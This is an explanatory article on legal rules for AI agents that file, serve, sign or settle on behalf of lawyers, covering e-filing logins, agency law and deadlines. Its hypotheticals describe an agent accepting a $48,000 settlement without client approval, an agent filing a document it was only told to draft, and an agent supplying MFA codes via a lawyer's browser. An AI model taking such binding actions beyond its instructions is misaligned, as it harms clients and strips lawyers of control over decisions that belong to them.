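# Safeguards for AI agents that take binding actions in legal practice

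## AI agents in a law office and the bodies that regulate lawyers

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to plan and carry out several steps with little or no human prompting between them. It acts through tools such as email or a court's e-filing portal. In a law office, an agent can research a question, draft a court paper, submit it, send it to the other side and enter the resulting dates in the calendar. Some of these steps are binding acts, meaning they change a client's legal position as soon as they happen. Filing a motion, signing a contract and accepting a settlement offer are all binding acts.

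Long-standing rules for lawyers determine who may sign a court paper, how closely a lawyer must supervise helpers, and who pays when something goes wrong. These rules were written for human signers and helpers, and courts and bar regulators are still working out how they apply when software acts instead.

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly, though mostly for modest tasks. *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites a survey in which 87% of general counsel (heads of company legal departments) reported that their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Summarising documents was the most common use. The large AI companies are now selling directly to lawyers. OpenAI released Astra for Law in September 2026 alongside 26 plugins from legal software vendors, as Ambrogi reported in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (2026).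 Microsoft followed in October, becoming the fourth AI giant in five months to build a legal product line, by Ambrogi's count in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026).

### What separates an agent from a drafting tool

*How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (Butler, 2026) describes a webinar for courts in which Ankita Upadhyay of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters said, "Generative AI gives you an answer. Agentic AI takes an action." Someone who picks up a flawed draft may notice the flaw before using it, but an agent can send a letter or file a paper before anybody looks. Upadhyay added that when a document comes out of a long chain of automated choices, it is hard to tell afterwards where the lawyer's judgment stopped.

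Definitions of "agent" vary. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a standard textbook that defines agents as programs that operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A less demanding test is more useful for binding acts, because software can file a motion without goals of its own if it has a plan of several steps and a tool that can submit documents to the court.

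A program that emails a reminder every Monday acts on the world but plans nothing, so it is not an agent. A chatbot that writes a forty-page brief in answer to one request is not an agent either, because it cannot do anything with the brief. The same model becomes an agent if a firm gives it a login to the e-filing portal and leaves it to work through the job. The label therefore depends at least as much on the tools and permissions a firm grants as on the model.

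### One motion, from research to calendar

In a motion to dismiss, a defendant asks the court to throw out a lawsuit at the start. Somebody has to find the law, write the argument, complete the signature block, file the motion, make sure the other side gets it, and note the dates that follow.

AI products for lawyers are most developed in research and drafting. Thomson Reuters (2026) released a rebuilt version of its CoCounsel Legal assistant in August, with a feature called Brief Builder. A lawyer uploads the complaint and a short account of the client's story. According to Thomson Reuters' *How AI is learning to work like a senior associate*, the software then pauses for review at four points: to confirm the facts and parties, to propose arguments, to show the reasoning and citations behind each argument, and to produce the formatted brief. It handles five kinds of motion, including motions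 to dismiss. The workflow ends with the brief, so the software does not file it.

Anthropic's plugin for litigators has a similar limit. The launch announcement, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), lists tasks from demand letters to brief drafting, but not filing. The plugin's documentation, *litigation-legal*, describes every output as a draft for a lawyer's review and requires "explicit confirmation" before anything is filed, sent or executed.

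A paper ends with a signature block, which carries the lawyer's name, contact details and signature. On an electronic document the signature is often a typed name after "/s/", which any drafting model can supply. Glade's *Beyond ECF* (2026) describes bankruptcy software that generates signatures and dates across a whole packet in one pass, so that every date matches the day of filing. Glade says this solves a clerical problem, in which courts reject petitions that an office prepares one day and files the next with mismatched dates. But a date that software sets to match the filing is poor evidence of when anybody read the document. For contracts, Anthropic's announcement describes a connector to the signing service Docusign that covers an agreement from drafting through signature.

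Submitting the motion puts it before the court. A lawyer normally does this by logging in to a portal with a personal e-filing account. Some courts also accept papers through approved private companies, and Madera Superior Court (2026), a trial court in California, lists InfoTrack as one of them. InfoTrack now lets AI agents use its service through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. The agent sends the documents, and InfoTrack's software extracts the case details and calculates the fee. The software then shows the user a summary with a request to confirm. If nobody responds, the filing stays a saved draft. In the company's demonstration, a user attaches four documents in a Texas divorce, reads a summary of the court, the parties, the papers and a $70 cost, and types one sentence of approval, after which the agent submits the filing.

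InfoTrack tells developers that "an agent still files as a person." Each user signs in with an individual account, and each filing is attributed to the account's owner, even when a product files autonomously. The company advises against sharing one login across a firm. A sign-in can last 30 days, so an agent may file in a lawyer's name weeks after the lawyer last used the system.

Other makers set different limits on what the software does. Clio, which sells practice management software, uses AI to fill in the filing from documents in the case, and the user reviews each section before submitting the filing. Glade files directly in seven bankruptcy districts; the 94 districts in its headline are those whose notices the software can read. Skyvern's *How to Automate Legal and Court Filing Submissions on E-Filing Portals* (2026) advertises a more general method, in which an agent operates the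 court's web pages through a browser, much as a paralegal would.

Once the motion is filed, the other side must receive it. In many courts the portal notifies the opposing lawyers, so the motion is filed and served (formally delivered to the other party) at the same time. When a lawsuit begins, somebody usually has to deliver the papers because the defendant has no lawyer in the case yet. InfoTrack's agent tools can order that delivery too. InfoTrack shows a confirmation form if the user's program can display one. Otherwise, a different tool places the order after the user confirms in the chat. The chat confirmation is a weaker check because it relies on the agent having understood the conversation.

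The last step is to put hearings and deadlines in the calendar. Glade's software reads court notices, adds hearings to the calendar and calculates deadlines with fixed arithmetic, using AI only for the reading. Clio says its practice management AI turns court documents into calendar events. It has since added court monitoring, which can transfer deadlines to the case file. Anthropic's plugin checks court dockets weekly and computes "candidate" deadlines, a term that implies a lawyer decides the final date.

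All of this information comes from the products' makers, whose pages are good evidence of what the products offer but weak evidence of how reliably they work. A particular office may also be able to do more than its drafting product does alone. InfoTrack publishes a ready-made command for connecting its filing service to Claude, so a firm with the credentials can connect a drafting tool to a filing tool in an afternoon or so. An agent may also be the first to read the filing at the courthouse. Butler reports that the court in Palm Beach County, Florida, has an agent that identifies, classifies and routes incoming documents, and that it has processed up to five million of them.

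### Fabricated citations

A motion that passes through all these steps may still contain a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Language models compose text from patterns, and legal citations follow a very regular pattern of party names, volume, page and year, so a model can produce a plausible citation with no case behind it. This can happen even at an elite firm. Fortune (2026) reported that rival lawyers had found a hallucination (something a model has made up) in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell. Software can catch many of these errors. Free Law Project's *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (2026) suggests asking the model to verify every citation in a brief against the nonprofit's database of court opinions. Ambrogi's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that the software company Filevine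 has launched a checker that its chief executive rates at least as highly as the established services. A real case that does not support the sentence it follows is harder to catch, because the citation itself is accurate. Thomson Reuters sells a separate tool for that problem.

### Who makes the rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, addressed AI agents in December 2025 in the *Year 2 Report* of its Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence. The task force observed that early use of AI had centred on fairly low-risk work such as summaries and first drafts, and that "agentic" systems, which chain tasks together with growing autonomy, were now emerging (LawSites, *AI Has Moved From Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession*, 2025). It left open who is liable for the harm when such a system errs, naming the developer,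 the data provider, the deployer and the person who relied on the output as candidates, and suggested that courts might resolve much of this case by case. Joe Stephens, a public defender and law professor, doubted that waiting was wise. In Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), he argued that old ideas of fault and intent fit less well as AI grows more independent, and that lawyers without strong technical skills will struggle to spot its misuse.

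The report is not binding. The ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report* presents it as a resource for lawyers and judges, which gives it very little legal authority.

Legislatures and courts make the binding rules. In most American states, the highest court controls the licensing of lawyers and adopts their rules of conduct, while a disciplinary office or an official state bar handles complaints. The ABA has no power over licences, but it writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which take effect only where a state adopts them, often with changes. For example, Model Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyer assistance, applies to a lawyer in Ohio only through Ohio's version.

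| Source | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone it covers, including courts, unless it conflicts with a constitution |
| Court rule | A court, or a rule-making body with power from a statute or constitution | Binds everyone who litigates in that court |
| Conduct rule | Usually a state's highest court | Binds the lawyers under that court's authority; a breach can lead to discipline |
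| Comment to a rule | The drafters of the rule | Helps to interpret the rule; adds no duty of its own |
| Ethics opinion | A committee of a bar body | Usually advisory, though courts may find it persuasive |
| Practical guidance | A bar body, regulator or task force | No force of its own |

The order has exceptions. Pennsylvania's constitution, for example, lets the state's Supreme Court make rules for lawyers and suspends any statute that conflicts with them. The authority of comments also varies. New York's courts adopted the conduct rules without the comments, which the state bar association publishes itself. A judge's standing order applies only to that judge's cases, but to a lawyer appearing in one of them, it matters more than any number of opinions.

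Most of what bar bodies have written about AI belongs in the lower rows. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, on lawyers' use of generative AI, is advisory, and California's 2026 AI guidance is practical. Such texts often use the word "must", sometimes to restate a duty from a binding rule and sometimes only to express the committee's view of good practice. A careful reader therefore traces each "must" back to a rule before relying on it.

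In England and Wales, Parliament set the framework for regulating lawyers in the Legal Services Act 2007. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, while the Law Society and the Bar Council represent the two professions. The Civil Procedure Rules govern how parties conduct civil cases.

### Sanction, discipline and malpractice

A lawyer whose agent goes wrong can face three separate proceedings. One is for sanctions, which are penalties a court imposes for misconduct in a case before it. The judge can start the process without a complaint, and can fine the lawyer, order payment of the opponent's legal fees, strike out the offending document or, in serious cases, dismiss the claim. Dismissal hurts the client, who may not have known about the misconduct.

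The licensing authority imposes discipline, which concerns the lawyer's fitness to practise. Discipline ranges from a reprimand to suspension or disbarment (loss of the licence). Most American states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. A judge who has sanctioned a lawyer may also refer the matter to the licensing authority, which reaches its own decision.

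In a malpractice claim, a client sues a lawyer for money. The client has to prove that the lawyer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent lawyer, and caused a loss by doing so. Breaking a conduct rule does not automatically give the client a claim, though a court may treat the breach as evidence of carelessness.

Similar mistakes can therefore have very different results. If an agent files the motion to dismiss with an invented case in it, and the motion would have failed anyway, the judge may well impose a fine and the licensing authority may open a file, but the client has probably lost too little to sue over. If the agent instead enters the wrong date and the client's own claim expires, a sanction is less likely because nobody has misled the court, but the malpractice claim could be for the full value of the lawsuit. The agent has no licence to lose and, as the law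 stands, no legal personality, so each of these consequences falls on a person or a firm.

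## How filing, service and signature bind a client

A step is binding if it would change the client's rights, duties or deadlines even if nobody did anything afterwards. Drafting a brief changes none of these, and neither does making a calendar entry, although a wrong date may lead to a missed deadline later. Filing a motion to dismiss can change the client's rights immediately. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 12, a defendant who files such a motion and leaves out an available objection to personal jurisdiction (the court's power over that defendant) ordinarily loses the objection. An agent that files an incomplete motion can therefore lose the client a defence before the judge reads the motion.

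Letters are harder to classify. A letter that only complains about the other side's conduct usually doesn't change the client's legal position. If the letter also offers to settle for $30,000, the recipient can make a contract by accepting, so sending it is a binding act even before a reply arrives.

When an AI agent files, serves or signs a document, the law has to connect the software to the lawyer and then the lawyer to the client. For court papers, the connection to the lawyer comes mainly from the e-filing account. For contracts, it depends on looser rules about automated dealing. The connection from lawyer to client comes from the law of agency, which courts developed for people.

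### Filing through a lawyer's account

Federal courts have had a single rule on electronic signatures since December 2018. Campbell's *Summary of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2017) presented it to the Supreme Court as a uniform national provision, with matching changes for appeals, bankruptcy and criminal cases. The University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders* gives the text for civil cases, Rule 5(d)(3)(C). A filing made through a person's e-filing account counts as that person's signature if they authorised it and their name is on a signature block. The person does not have to submit the filing themselves, so most disputes about an agent's filing would be about whether the person authorised it.

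If a lawyer reads the final motion and tells the agent to file it, the lawyer has signed it, and the agent's part matters no more than a paralegal's would. The answer is less clear if the lawyer tells the agent to answer any opposition that comes in, and the agent later writes and files a reply that the lawyer has never seen. The lawyer authorised a filing but not this document, and the rule does not address whether that is enough. A court would probably treat the reply as signed, because otherwise lawyers could avoid responsibility by not reading what their agents file.

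The difficult case is when an agent told only to draft a document files it anyway. By the wording of the national rule, the lawyer has not signed the document, but it is still on the court's record. Under the Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1* and the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-4*, filing is complete once the clerk has received the whole document and the system has sent its electronic notice, regardless of what the lawyer intended.

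The California rule also makes a signature harder to disown. It treats a document as signed by the person named as signatory if it was filed with that person's login, and it does not mention authorisation separately. The signature then binds that person for every purpose, including the certification under Rule 11. A local rule must be consistent with the national one, so the lawyer could still argue that an unauthorised filing is not a signature, but would have to explain to the judge why a drafting tool had the password.

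Not every court treats submission as filing. In amendments to their electronic filing rules, the Maine courts (2026) define acceptance as a document's entry into the case file, which happens only after a clerk has checked that it complies with the procedural rules. An agent's mistaken submission can therefore wait in a queue before it enters the case file, but the clerk does not check whether the client wanted the filing.

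When several lawyers sign a joint document in the Northern District of California, the filer attests that the others agreed to the filing and keeps proof until a year after the case ends. An agent that automatically inserts this attestation makes a factual claim in the filer's name that the other lawyers consented.

### Who may use the login

Courts disagree about whether lawyers may let anyone else use their e-filing account. The Northern District of California allows it, provided the lawyer remains fully responsible for whatever the other person files. The court's help page, *Only Attorneys & Pro Se Litigants May E-File*, recommends this arrangement to paralegals and secretaries.

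The bankruptcy court in the same district takes nearly the opposite position. The Northern District of California Bankruptcy Court's *5005-1. Electronic Case Filing (ECF)* bars lawyers from letting anyone else use their password, except as the court's procedures allow. A lawyer who files there also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they have reviewed the document to make sure it matches the original. A lawyer has to do this review, even though it checks only the copy and not the legal argument.

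Other courts fall in between. The Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* limits use of a login to the filer's "authorized agent". The Central District of California tells lawyers not to lend a login to another lawyer, and the Central District of Illinois' *Local Rule 11.4* requires each signed document to be filed under the signing lawyer's login. The Western District of Pennsylvania Bankruptcy Court's *Rule 5005-5 CM/ECF System Passwords* prohibits any voluntary sharing of a login, and violations can lead to sanctions or loss of the account.

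These provisions refer to persons, lawyers and agents, and an AI agent is not clearly any of them. The strict courts presumably want a lawyer personally involved in each filing, so it seems weak to argue that the software is a tool, like a browser that remembers passwords, and that nobody has therefore shared the login. The argument is even weaker if a software company runs the agent on its own servers and stores the password there, because the company is a legal person and the lawyer has given it the login.

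Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) is useful against a stolen password, but it is poor evidence that a human approved a filing. PACER (2026), the federal courts' online records service, requires it from everyone whose account can file. PACER's *MFA Tips and Resources* (2025) allows up to ten authentication apps on a shared account and accepts apps that run inside a web browser. It also points users to a test system where they can check that their scripts still work. An agent that controls a lawyer's browser might therefore be able to supply the one-time code as well as the password.

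### Service on the other side

Serving a paper usually starts a deadline for the party who receives it. Rule 4 covers the summons and complaint that begin a lawsuit. Someone who is at least 18 and not a party must deliver them, so an AI agent can order service but cannot perform it. Once served, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond. A defendant who does nothing risks a default judgment, which means losing without a hearing on the merits.

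A plaintiff can avoid formal delivery by asking the defendant to waive it. A defendant in the United States who returns the signed form has 60 days from the date of the request to answer. The defendant gives up any objection to how the papers arrived, but can still object to the court's jurisdiction and to the place of the lawsuit. If both parties are in the United States, a defendant who fails to sign without good cause must pay for formal service. An agent that sorts a company's mail could bind the company by returning the form, or cost it money by discarding the request.

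Rule 5 covers most later papers. Service through the court's system is complete on filing for every registered user. Email outside the system counts only if the recipient has consented to it in writing. The consent requirement matters for discovery requests (demands for documents or answers from the other side), because Rule 5 forbids filing them until someone uses them in the case. If an agent emails such a request to a lawyer who never consented, the request has not been served and the deadline to respond has not started, even if the agent's log records it as served.

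Electronic service also fails if the sender learns that the paper did not arrive. It is unclear whether a lawyer has "learned" this when the bounce notice went to a mailbox that only software reads, but a lawyer who chose that arrangement would have difficulty claiming not to have known.

Service can bind the sender too. Under Rule 68, a defendant may serve an offer to accept a judgment on stated terms. If the plaintiff accepts within 14 days and files the papers, the clerk must enter judgment. An agent that serves such an offer without permission lets the plaintiff decide whether the lawsuit ends on those terms.

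| Act | When it takes effect | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Filing in federal court | When the court's system receives the document and sends its notice, under typical local rules | The paper is on the record |
| Service through the court's system | On filing, unless the filer learns that it failed | The recipient's time to respond starts |
| Service by email | On sending, if the recipient consented in writing | The same |
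| Acceptance of an offer | Under ordinary contract rules, usually on sending | A contract, if the sender had authority |

### Contracts made by software

American law has accepted contracts made by computers for a quarter of a century. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual, which easily covers an AI agent.

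Section 14 of the model act contains three rules, which Minnesota has enacted (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Sec. 325L.14*, 2025). Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for example when the individual clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. This section would therefore allow two firms' agents to settle a case without the lawyers knowing until afterward.

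Section 14 removes the objection that no human was present, but it does not identify the person whom the contract binds. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, which makes AI agents for the web, points out that Congress did not define attribution and left it to existing common-law principles. That caused little trouble while programs did exactly what somebody had specified. E-SIGN also excludes official court documents such as briefs and pleadings, so it applies to a settlement email but not to a motion.

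### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The common law of agency does not fit software, though it would be the natural place to look for rules on attribution. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) draws its definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. A program cannot agree to anything or owe anybody a duty, and the Restatement treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. English law reaches the same result, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law*, because only a human or an entity with legal personality, such as a company, can be an agent.

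*AI Agents are not ready* also objects that it is hard in practice to identify a single principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. A company that supplies the software can still be an agent. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

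I think a lawyer is probably less safe when software exceeds its instructions than when an employee does, or at least a court could easily see it that way.

An employee who exceeds their authority may not bind the employer, but a tool has no authority to exceed, so whatever it sends looks like the user's own message.

### The client and the lawyer

A lawyer is legally the client's agent, and the client usually bears the consequences of the lawyer's conduct in court. The leading case is Link v. Wabash Railroad (1962). Link had sued the railroad over a collision, and the case was six years old when the judge set a pretrial conference. On the morning of the conference, Link's lawyer telephoned to say he was busy with papers for another court. The judge dismissed the case when the lawyer failed to appear, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. Justice Harlan reasoned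 that Link had chosen this lawyer freely and could not escape the results of the lawyer's acts or omissions. Justice Black, dissenting, thought it unjust to punish a client for a lawyer's fault. The majority answered that the client could sue the lawyer for malpractice.

Under Link, a client has only a weak argument that a filing by the lawyer's AI agent shouldn't bind them because they didn't choose the software. The client chose the lawyer, and the filing counts as the lawyer's. Abandonment is an exception. In Maples v. Thomas (2012), the Supreme Court excused a prisoner's missed deadline because his lawyers had left the case without telling him, and so were no longer his agents. The exception might cover a lawyer who leaves software running and disappears, but not one who is only careless.

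Settlement works differently, because Model Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle. A lawyer has actual authority to accept an offer only if the client has approved it, specifically or in advance. Apparent authority can bind a client without such approval if the other side reasonably believes that the lawyer may settle. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can sign for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough, because the distributor's belief has to rest on something the principal did, such as making her the manager.

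States disagree about whether hiring a lawyer gives the lawyer apparent authority to settle. In Fennell v. TLB Kent (1989), a federal appeals court refused to hold a client to a $10,000 settlement because hiring a lawyer and letting the lawyer negotiate does not create that authority. Georgia's Supreme Court, however, held in Brumbelow v. Northern Propane Gas (1983) that a lawyer's apparent authority includes settlement unless the other side knows of a limit.

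### An acceptance at $48,000

Suppose a customer has sued a small company. The company's lawyer gives an AI agent access to the lawyer's email and tells it to "try to settle below $50,000". The customer's lawyer offers to settle for $48,000, and the agent replies under the lawyer's name, "We accept." The company has not approved any figure and does not know about the exchange.

On its face the email is an acceptance, since contract law goes by what a reasonable reader would understand. Some states also require a signed writing. A New York appeals court held in Matter of Philadelphia Insurance Indemnity Co. v. Kendall (2021) that an email can satisfy that requirement if a lawyer, intending to accept, presses "send" from an account identifiable as the lawyer's. Here the agent sent the email, so the customer would have to argue that the lawyer's instruction to the agent supplied the intent.

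It is also hard to say what that instruction allowed. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss wants a document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75, and probably has authority to do so, because a reasonable person could believe that the boss would agree. A human paralegal told to "try to settle" could not so easily believe that this included closing the deal, since paralegals know that clients decide on settlements. But that test limits the authority of a legal agent, which the software is not, and the customer's lawyer saw only a clear message from the right address.

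The customer would argue that the client is bound because the lawyer chose the tool, gave it access to the mailbox and set a range that includes $48,000. Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) supports the part of this argument that concerns the lawyer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong statement about bereavement fares and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But the tribunal awarded about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce a contract that the chatbot had made.

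Quoine v B2C2 (2020) is closer because it concerned contracts between trading programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, because the programs did only what they were coded to do. Nobody coded the $48,000 acceptance, so that method is hard to apply to a language model. The result still helps the customer, who had even less reason than B2C2 to suspect a mistake because $48,000 was an ordinary figure.

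The company would answer that it is not bound, because both cases concern businesses and their own software, whereas here a lawyer stands between the company and the software. Even if the email counts as the lawyer's, the lawyer had no actual authority, and the company did nothing to suggest otherwise. The company should win on this argument in a state that follows the reasoning in Fennell, but would probably lose in Georgia. In any state, it could also become bound through ratification, by paying the money or otherwise adopting the deal after learning of it.

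If the settlement binds the company, the company can sue the lawyer for malpractice but has to prove a loss. If the customer would have taken $40,000, the loss is $8,000. If a trial would have cost the company $90,000, there may be no loss. If the settlement does not bind the company, the customer may have a claim against the lawyer instead, because a person who purports to contract for someone else ordinarily warrants that they have the authority to do so. Either way, the lawyer risks discipline for making a decision that belonged to the client.

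If the company had told its lawyer in advance to accept anything below $50,000, the lawyer would have had actual authority, and the acceptance would very likely bind the company. If instead each of the agent's emails had carried a notice that no settlement was final until the client confirmed it, the customer's lawyer could not reasonably have relied on the words "We accept", even in Georgia. The email system's records would look much the same in all these versions. Blycha and colleagues point out that technical protocols can show that software had permission to act, but not under what legal authority it did so. Here, proof of that authority would have to come from what the company told its lawyer.

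## Missed deadlines and steps that cannot be undone

The harm a mistaken filing or email does to the client depends partly on whether the lawyer can undo it. Lawyers can quickly fix some mistakes on their own. Others require a judge's permission, and a few cannot be fixed even by a judge.

A step is correctable as of right if the party can undo or replace it without permission. It is correctable with leave if a judge may allow or refuse the correction. It is final if no court has the power to correct it, or if the exceptions are so narrow that a careful lawyer plans as though there were none.

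Many steps become harder to correct as time passes. Under Civil Rule 15(a), a plaintiff can amend a complaint once without permission to correct a mistake, within 21 days of serving it or, if the defendant responds, within 21 days of the response. Later amendments need the judge's permission or the opponent's written consent. Until 2009, the right to amend ended as soon as the defendant answered, according to the State Bar of Michigan, so older court opinions describe a different rule.

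| Step | Degree | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint with a mistake in it | As of right at first, then with leave | Judges usually give leave if the change is fair to the other side |
| Answer that omits an objection to personal jurisdiction | As of right for 21 days, then normally final | One amendment under Rule 15(a) |
| Motion to dismiss that omits the same objection | Normally final at once | Very little |
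| Silence for 30 days after a request for admission | With leave | Withdrawal of the admission |
| Second voluntary dismissal of the same claim | Normally final | Relief from the judgment, in rare cases |
| Disclosure of a privileged document | Often correctable in law, but not in practice | Evidence Rule 502 |
| Lawsuit that starts after the limitation period | Final if the defendant objects | A ground for pausing the period |
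| Late notice of appeal | With leave for a short time, then final | Reopening, for a party who had no notice of the judgment |

### Why similar steps have different consequences

Both rows on personal jurisdiction concern a defendant's failure to raise that objection. Under Rule 12(h)(1), a defendant who omits it from an answer, rather than from a motion to dismiss, can still add it within 21 days. An agent that chooses which of the two to file therefore also determines how long the lawyer has to catch the omission.

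An agent can also bind a client by doing nothing. Under Rule 36, one party may ask another to admit a list of statements. A recipient who does not reply within 30 days admits them all, and the admissions are conclusive for that case. Suppose an agent that sorts a delivery company's legal mail receives a request to admit that the company's driver ran a red light. The agent files the request under "discovery" and waits for instructions. If nobody replies, the company has admitted the statement by the 31st day. A judge may let the company withdraw the admission if that would help to decide the case on its merits and would not unfairly harm the other side.

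Voluntary dismissal is risky for an agent because a harmless notice can look identical to one that permanently ends the claim. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff may drop a lawsuit by filing a short notice if the defendant has not yet answered or asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). The first notice is normally "without prejudice", meaning the plaintiff can sue again, but a second notice covering the same claim counts as a decision against the plaintiff on the merits. An agent can tell them apart only if it knows about the earlier lawsuit, which another firm may have brought in state court. In Waetzig v. Halliburton Energy Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge may reopen a case after a voluntary dismissal without prejudice, but the plaintiff must still prove one of the limited grounds in Rule 60(b).

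Privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer. Under Evidence Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Under the rule's explanatory note, screening with advanced software may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. A firm that ran a tested tool over its documents therefore has a much stronger argument than one whose agent attached the wrong memo to an email that nobody checked. The judge can also order in advance, under Rule 502(d), that disclosures in the case do not waive privilege. Even if privilege survives, the opposing lawyer may have read the memo and learned which witness the client is worried about.

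A limitation period is the time within which a person must sue. Its expiry is normally a defence that a defendant can lose by failing to raise it, but no plaintiff should count on that. The plaintiffs in Pincay v. Andrews won a jury verdict under federal racketeering law in 1992, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2001 because they had sued too late. They recovered damages only because the jury had also found for them under California law.

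### Deadlines that no judge can extend

A jurisdictional deadline limits the court's power to hear a case, so a good excuse for missing it makes no difference. Dodson's *Jurisdictionality and Bowles v. Russell* (2007) explains that the other side cannot waive the deadline, judges cannot make exceptions out of fairness, a party may raise the missed deadline at any time, and the court must raise it if nobody else does.

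The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowles v. Russell* (2007). Keith Bowles, serving 15 years to life for murder in Ohio, lost a federal challenge to his imprisonment and missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. The trial judge reopened the appeal period and gave him 17 days, until 27 February 2004, although the statute allows only 14. Bowles filed on 26 February, two days after the statutory period ended.

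The Court held, by five votes to four, that the appeals court had no power to hear his case. Justice Thomas reasoned that Congress decides which cases federal courts may hear, so it can also decide when they may hear them. He acknowledged that such limits have severe consequences. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court's own clerk had refused a petition from a prisoner, Ryan Dickson, because it was one day late, and Dickson was executed without any justice having seen it.

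Justice Souter, dissenting, called it "intolerable" to treat people this way. He also pointed out that Bowles's lawyer could not have found the mistake by counting days on a calendar. The 14 days ran from the order's entry on the docket (the court's official list of filings and rulings), and the order showed only the date the judge signed it. An earlier judgment in the same case was dated 10 July but did not reach the docket until 28 July.

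Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this rule in *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017). Charmaine Hamer had lost an employment discrimination case, and her notice of appeal was due on 14 October 2015. Her lawyers wanted to withdraw, so the judge extended the deadline to 14 December to give her time to find new ones. Appellate Rule 4 caps such an extension at 30 days, but the statute sets no cap for a person who knew about the judgment. Hamer filed on 11 December, and the appeals court dismissed her case.

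The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. For an appeal from one federal court to another, a time limit set by statute is jurisdictional, while a limit that appears only in a court rule is a "claim-processing" rule, which the other side can waive or forfeit. The Court also held that judges must enforce such a rule when a party properly invokes it.

Bowles and Hamer both relied on a date that a judge gave them. Bowles lost his appeal because he filed two days after a statutory limit, while Hamer could still be heard despite filing four weeks after a limit set by a court rule. A date in a court order is usually the best source a calendaring agent could have, but for an appeal the software should also calculate the statutory date and use whichever is earlier.

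Judges occasionally find a way around even a jurisdictional limit. Washington v. Ryan (2016) was a death penalty case from Arizona. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, told the trial court to cancel its judgment and enter it again with effect from 9 June 2005, which made a late appeal timely. Few civil litigants could expect the same treatment.

English judges have more freedom and can extend even the time for an appeal. They generally follow Denton v TH White (2014) and consider how serious the delay was, why it happened and all the other circumstances.

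### Excusable neglect

Where a deadline is not absolute, a federal judge can often accept a late filing if the delay resulted from "excusable neglect". The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pioneer Investment Services Co. v. Brunswick Associates Limited Partnership* (1993). In that case, a group of creditors filed their claims in a bankruptcy 20 days after the deadline of 3 August 1989. The court had put the date in a notice about a creditors' meeting, without explaining what the date meant. One of the group's managers said he had asked their lawyer about a deadline and the lawyer had told him there was none.

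The Supreme Court excused them by five votes to four. It held that a judge should consider all the circumstances, including:

- the danger of unfair harm to the other side;
- the length of the delay and its effect on the case;
- the reason for the delay, including whether the late party could reasonably have controlled it;
- whether the late party acted in good faith.

The delay had harmed nobody, and the creditors had acted honestly. The Court considered the odd placement of the date important, but gave little weight to the lawyer's departure from his firm at the time. It also held that the lawyer's neglect counted as the clients' own, so the manager's question to the lawyer did not help them. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, argued that a judge should first decide whether the reason for the delay was good enough, and consider the harm only if it was. Lower courts still disagree about how far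 the other factors can outweigh a bad reason.

A judge can use the doctrine to extend the time for an appeal only if the party asks within 30 days after the deadline, and to reopen a judgment only if the party asks within a year of the judgment. A judge cannot use it to accept a late motion for a new trial under Rule 59, because Civil Rule 6(b) forbids extending that deadline.

### A paralegal's error and a mislabelled notice

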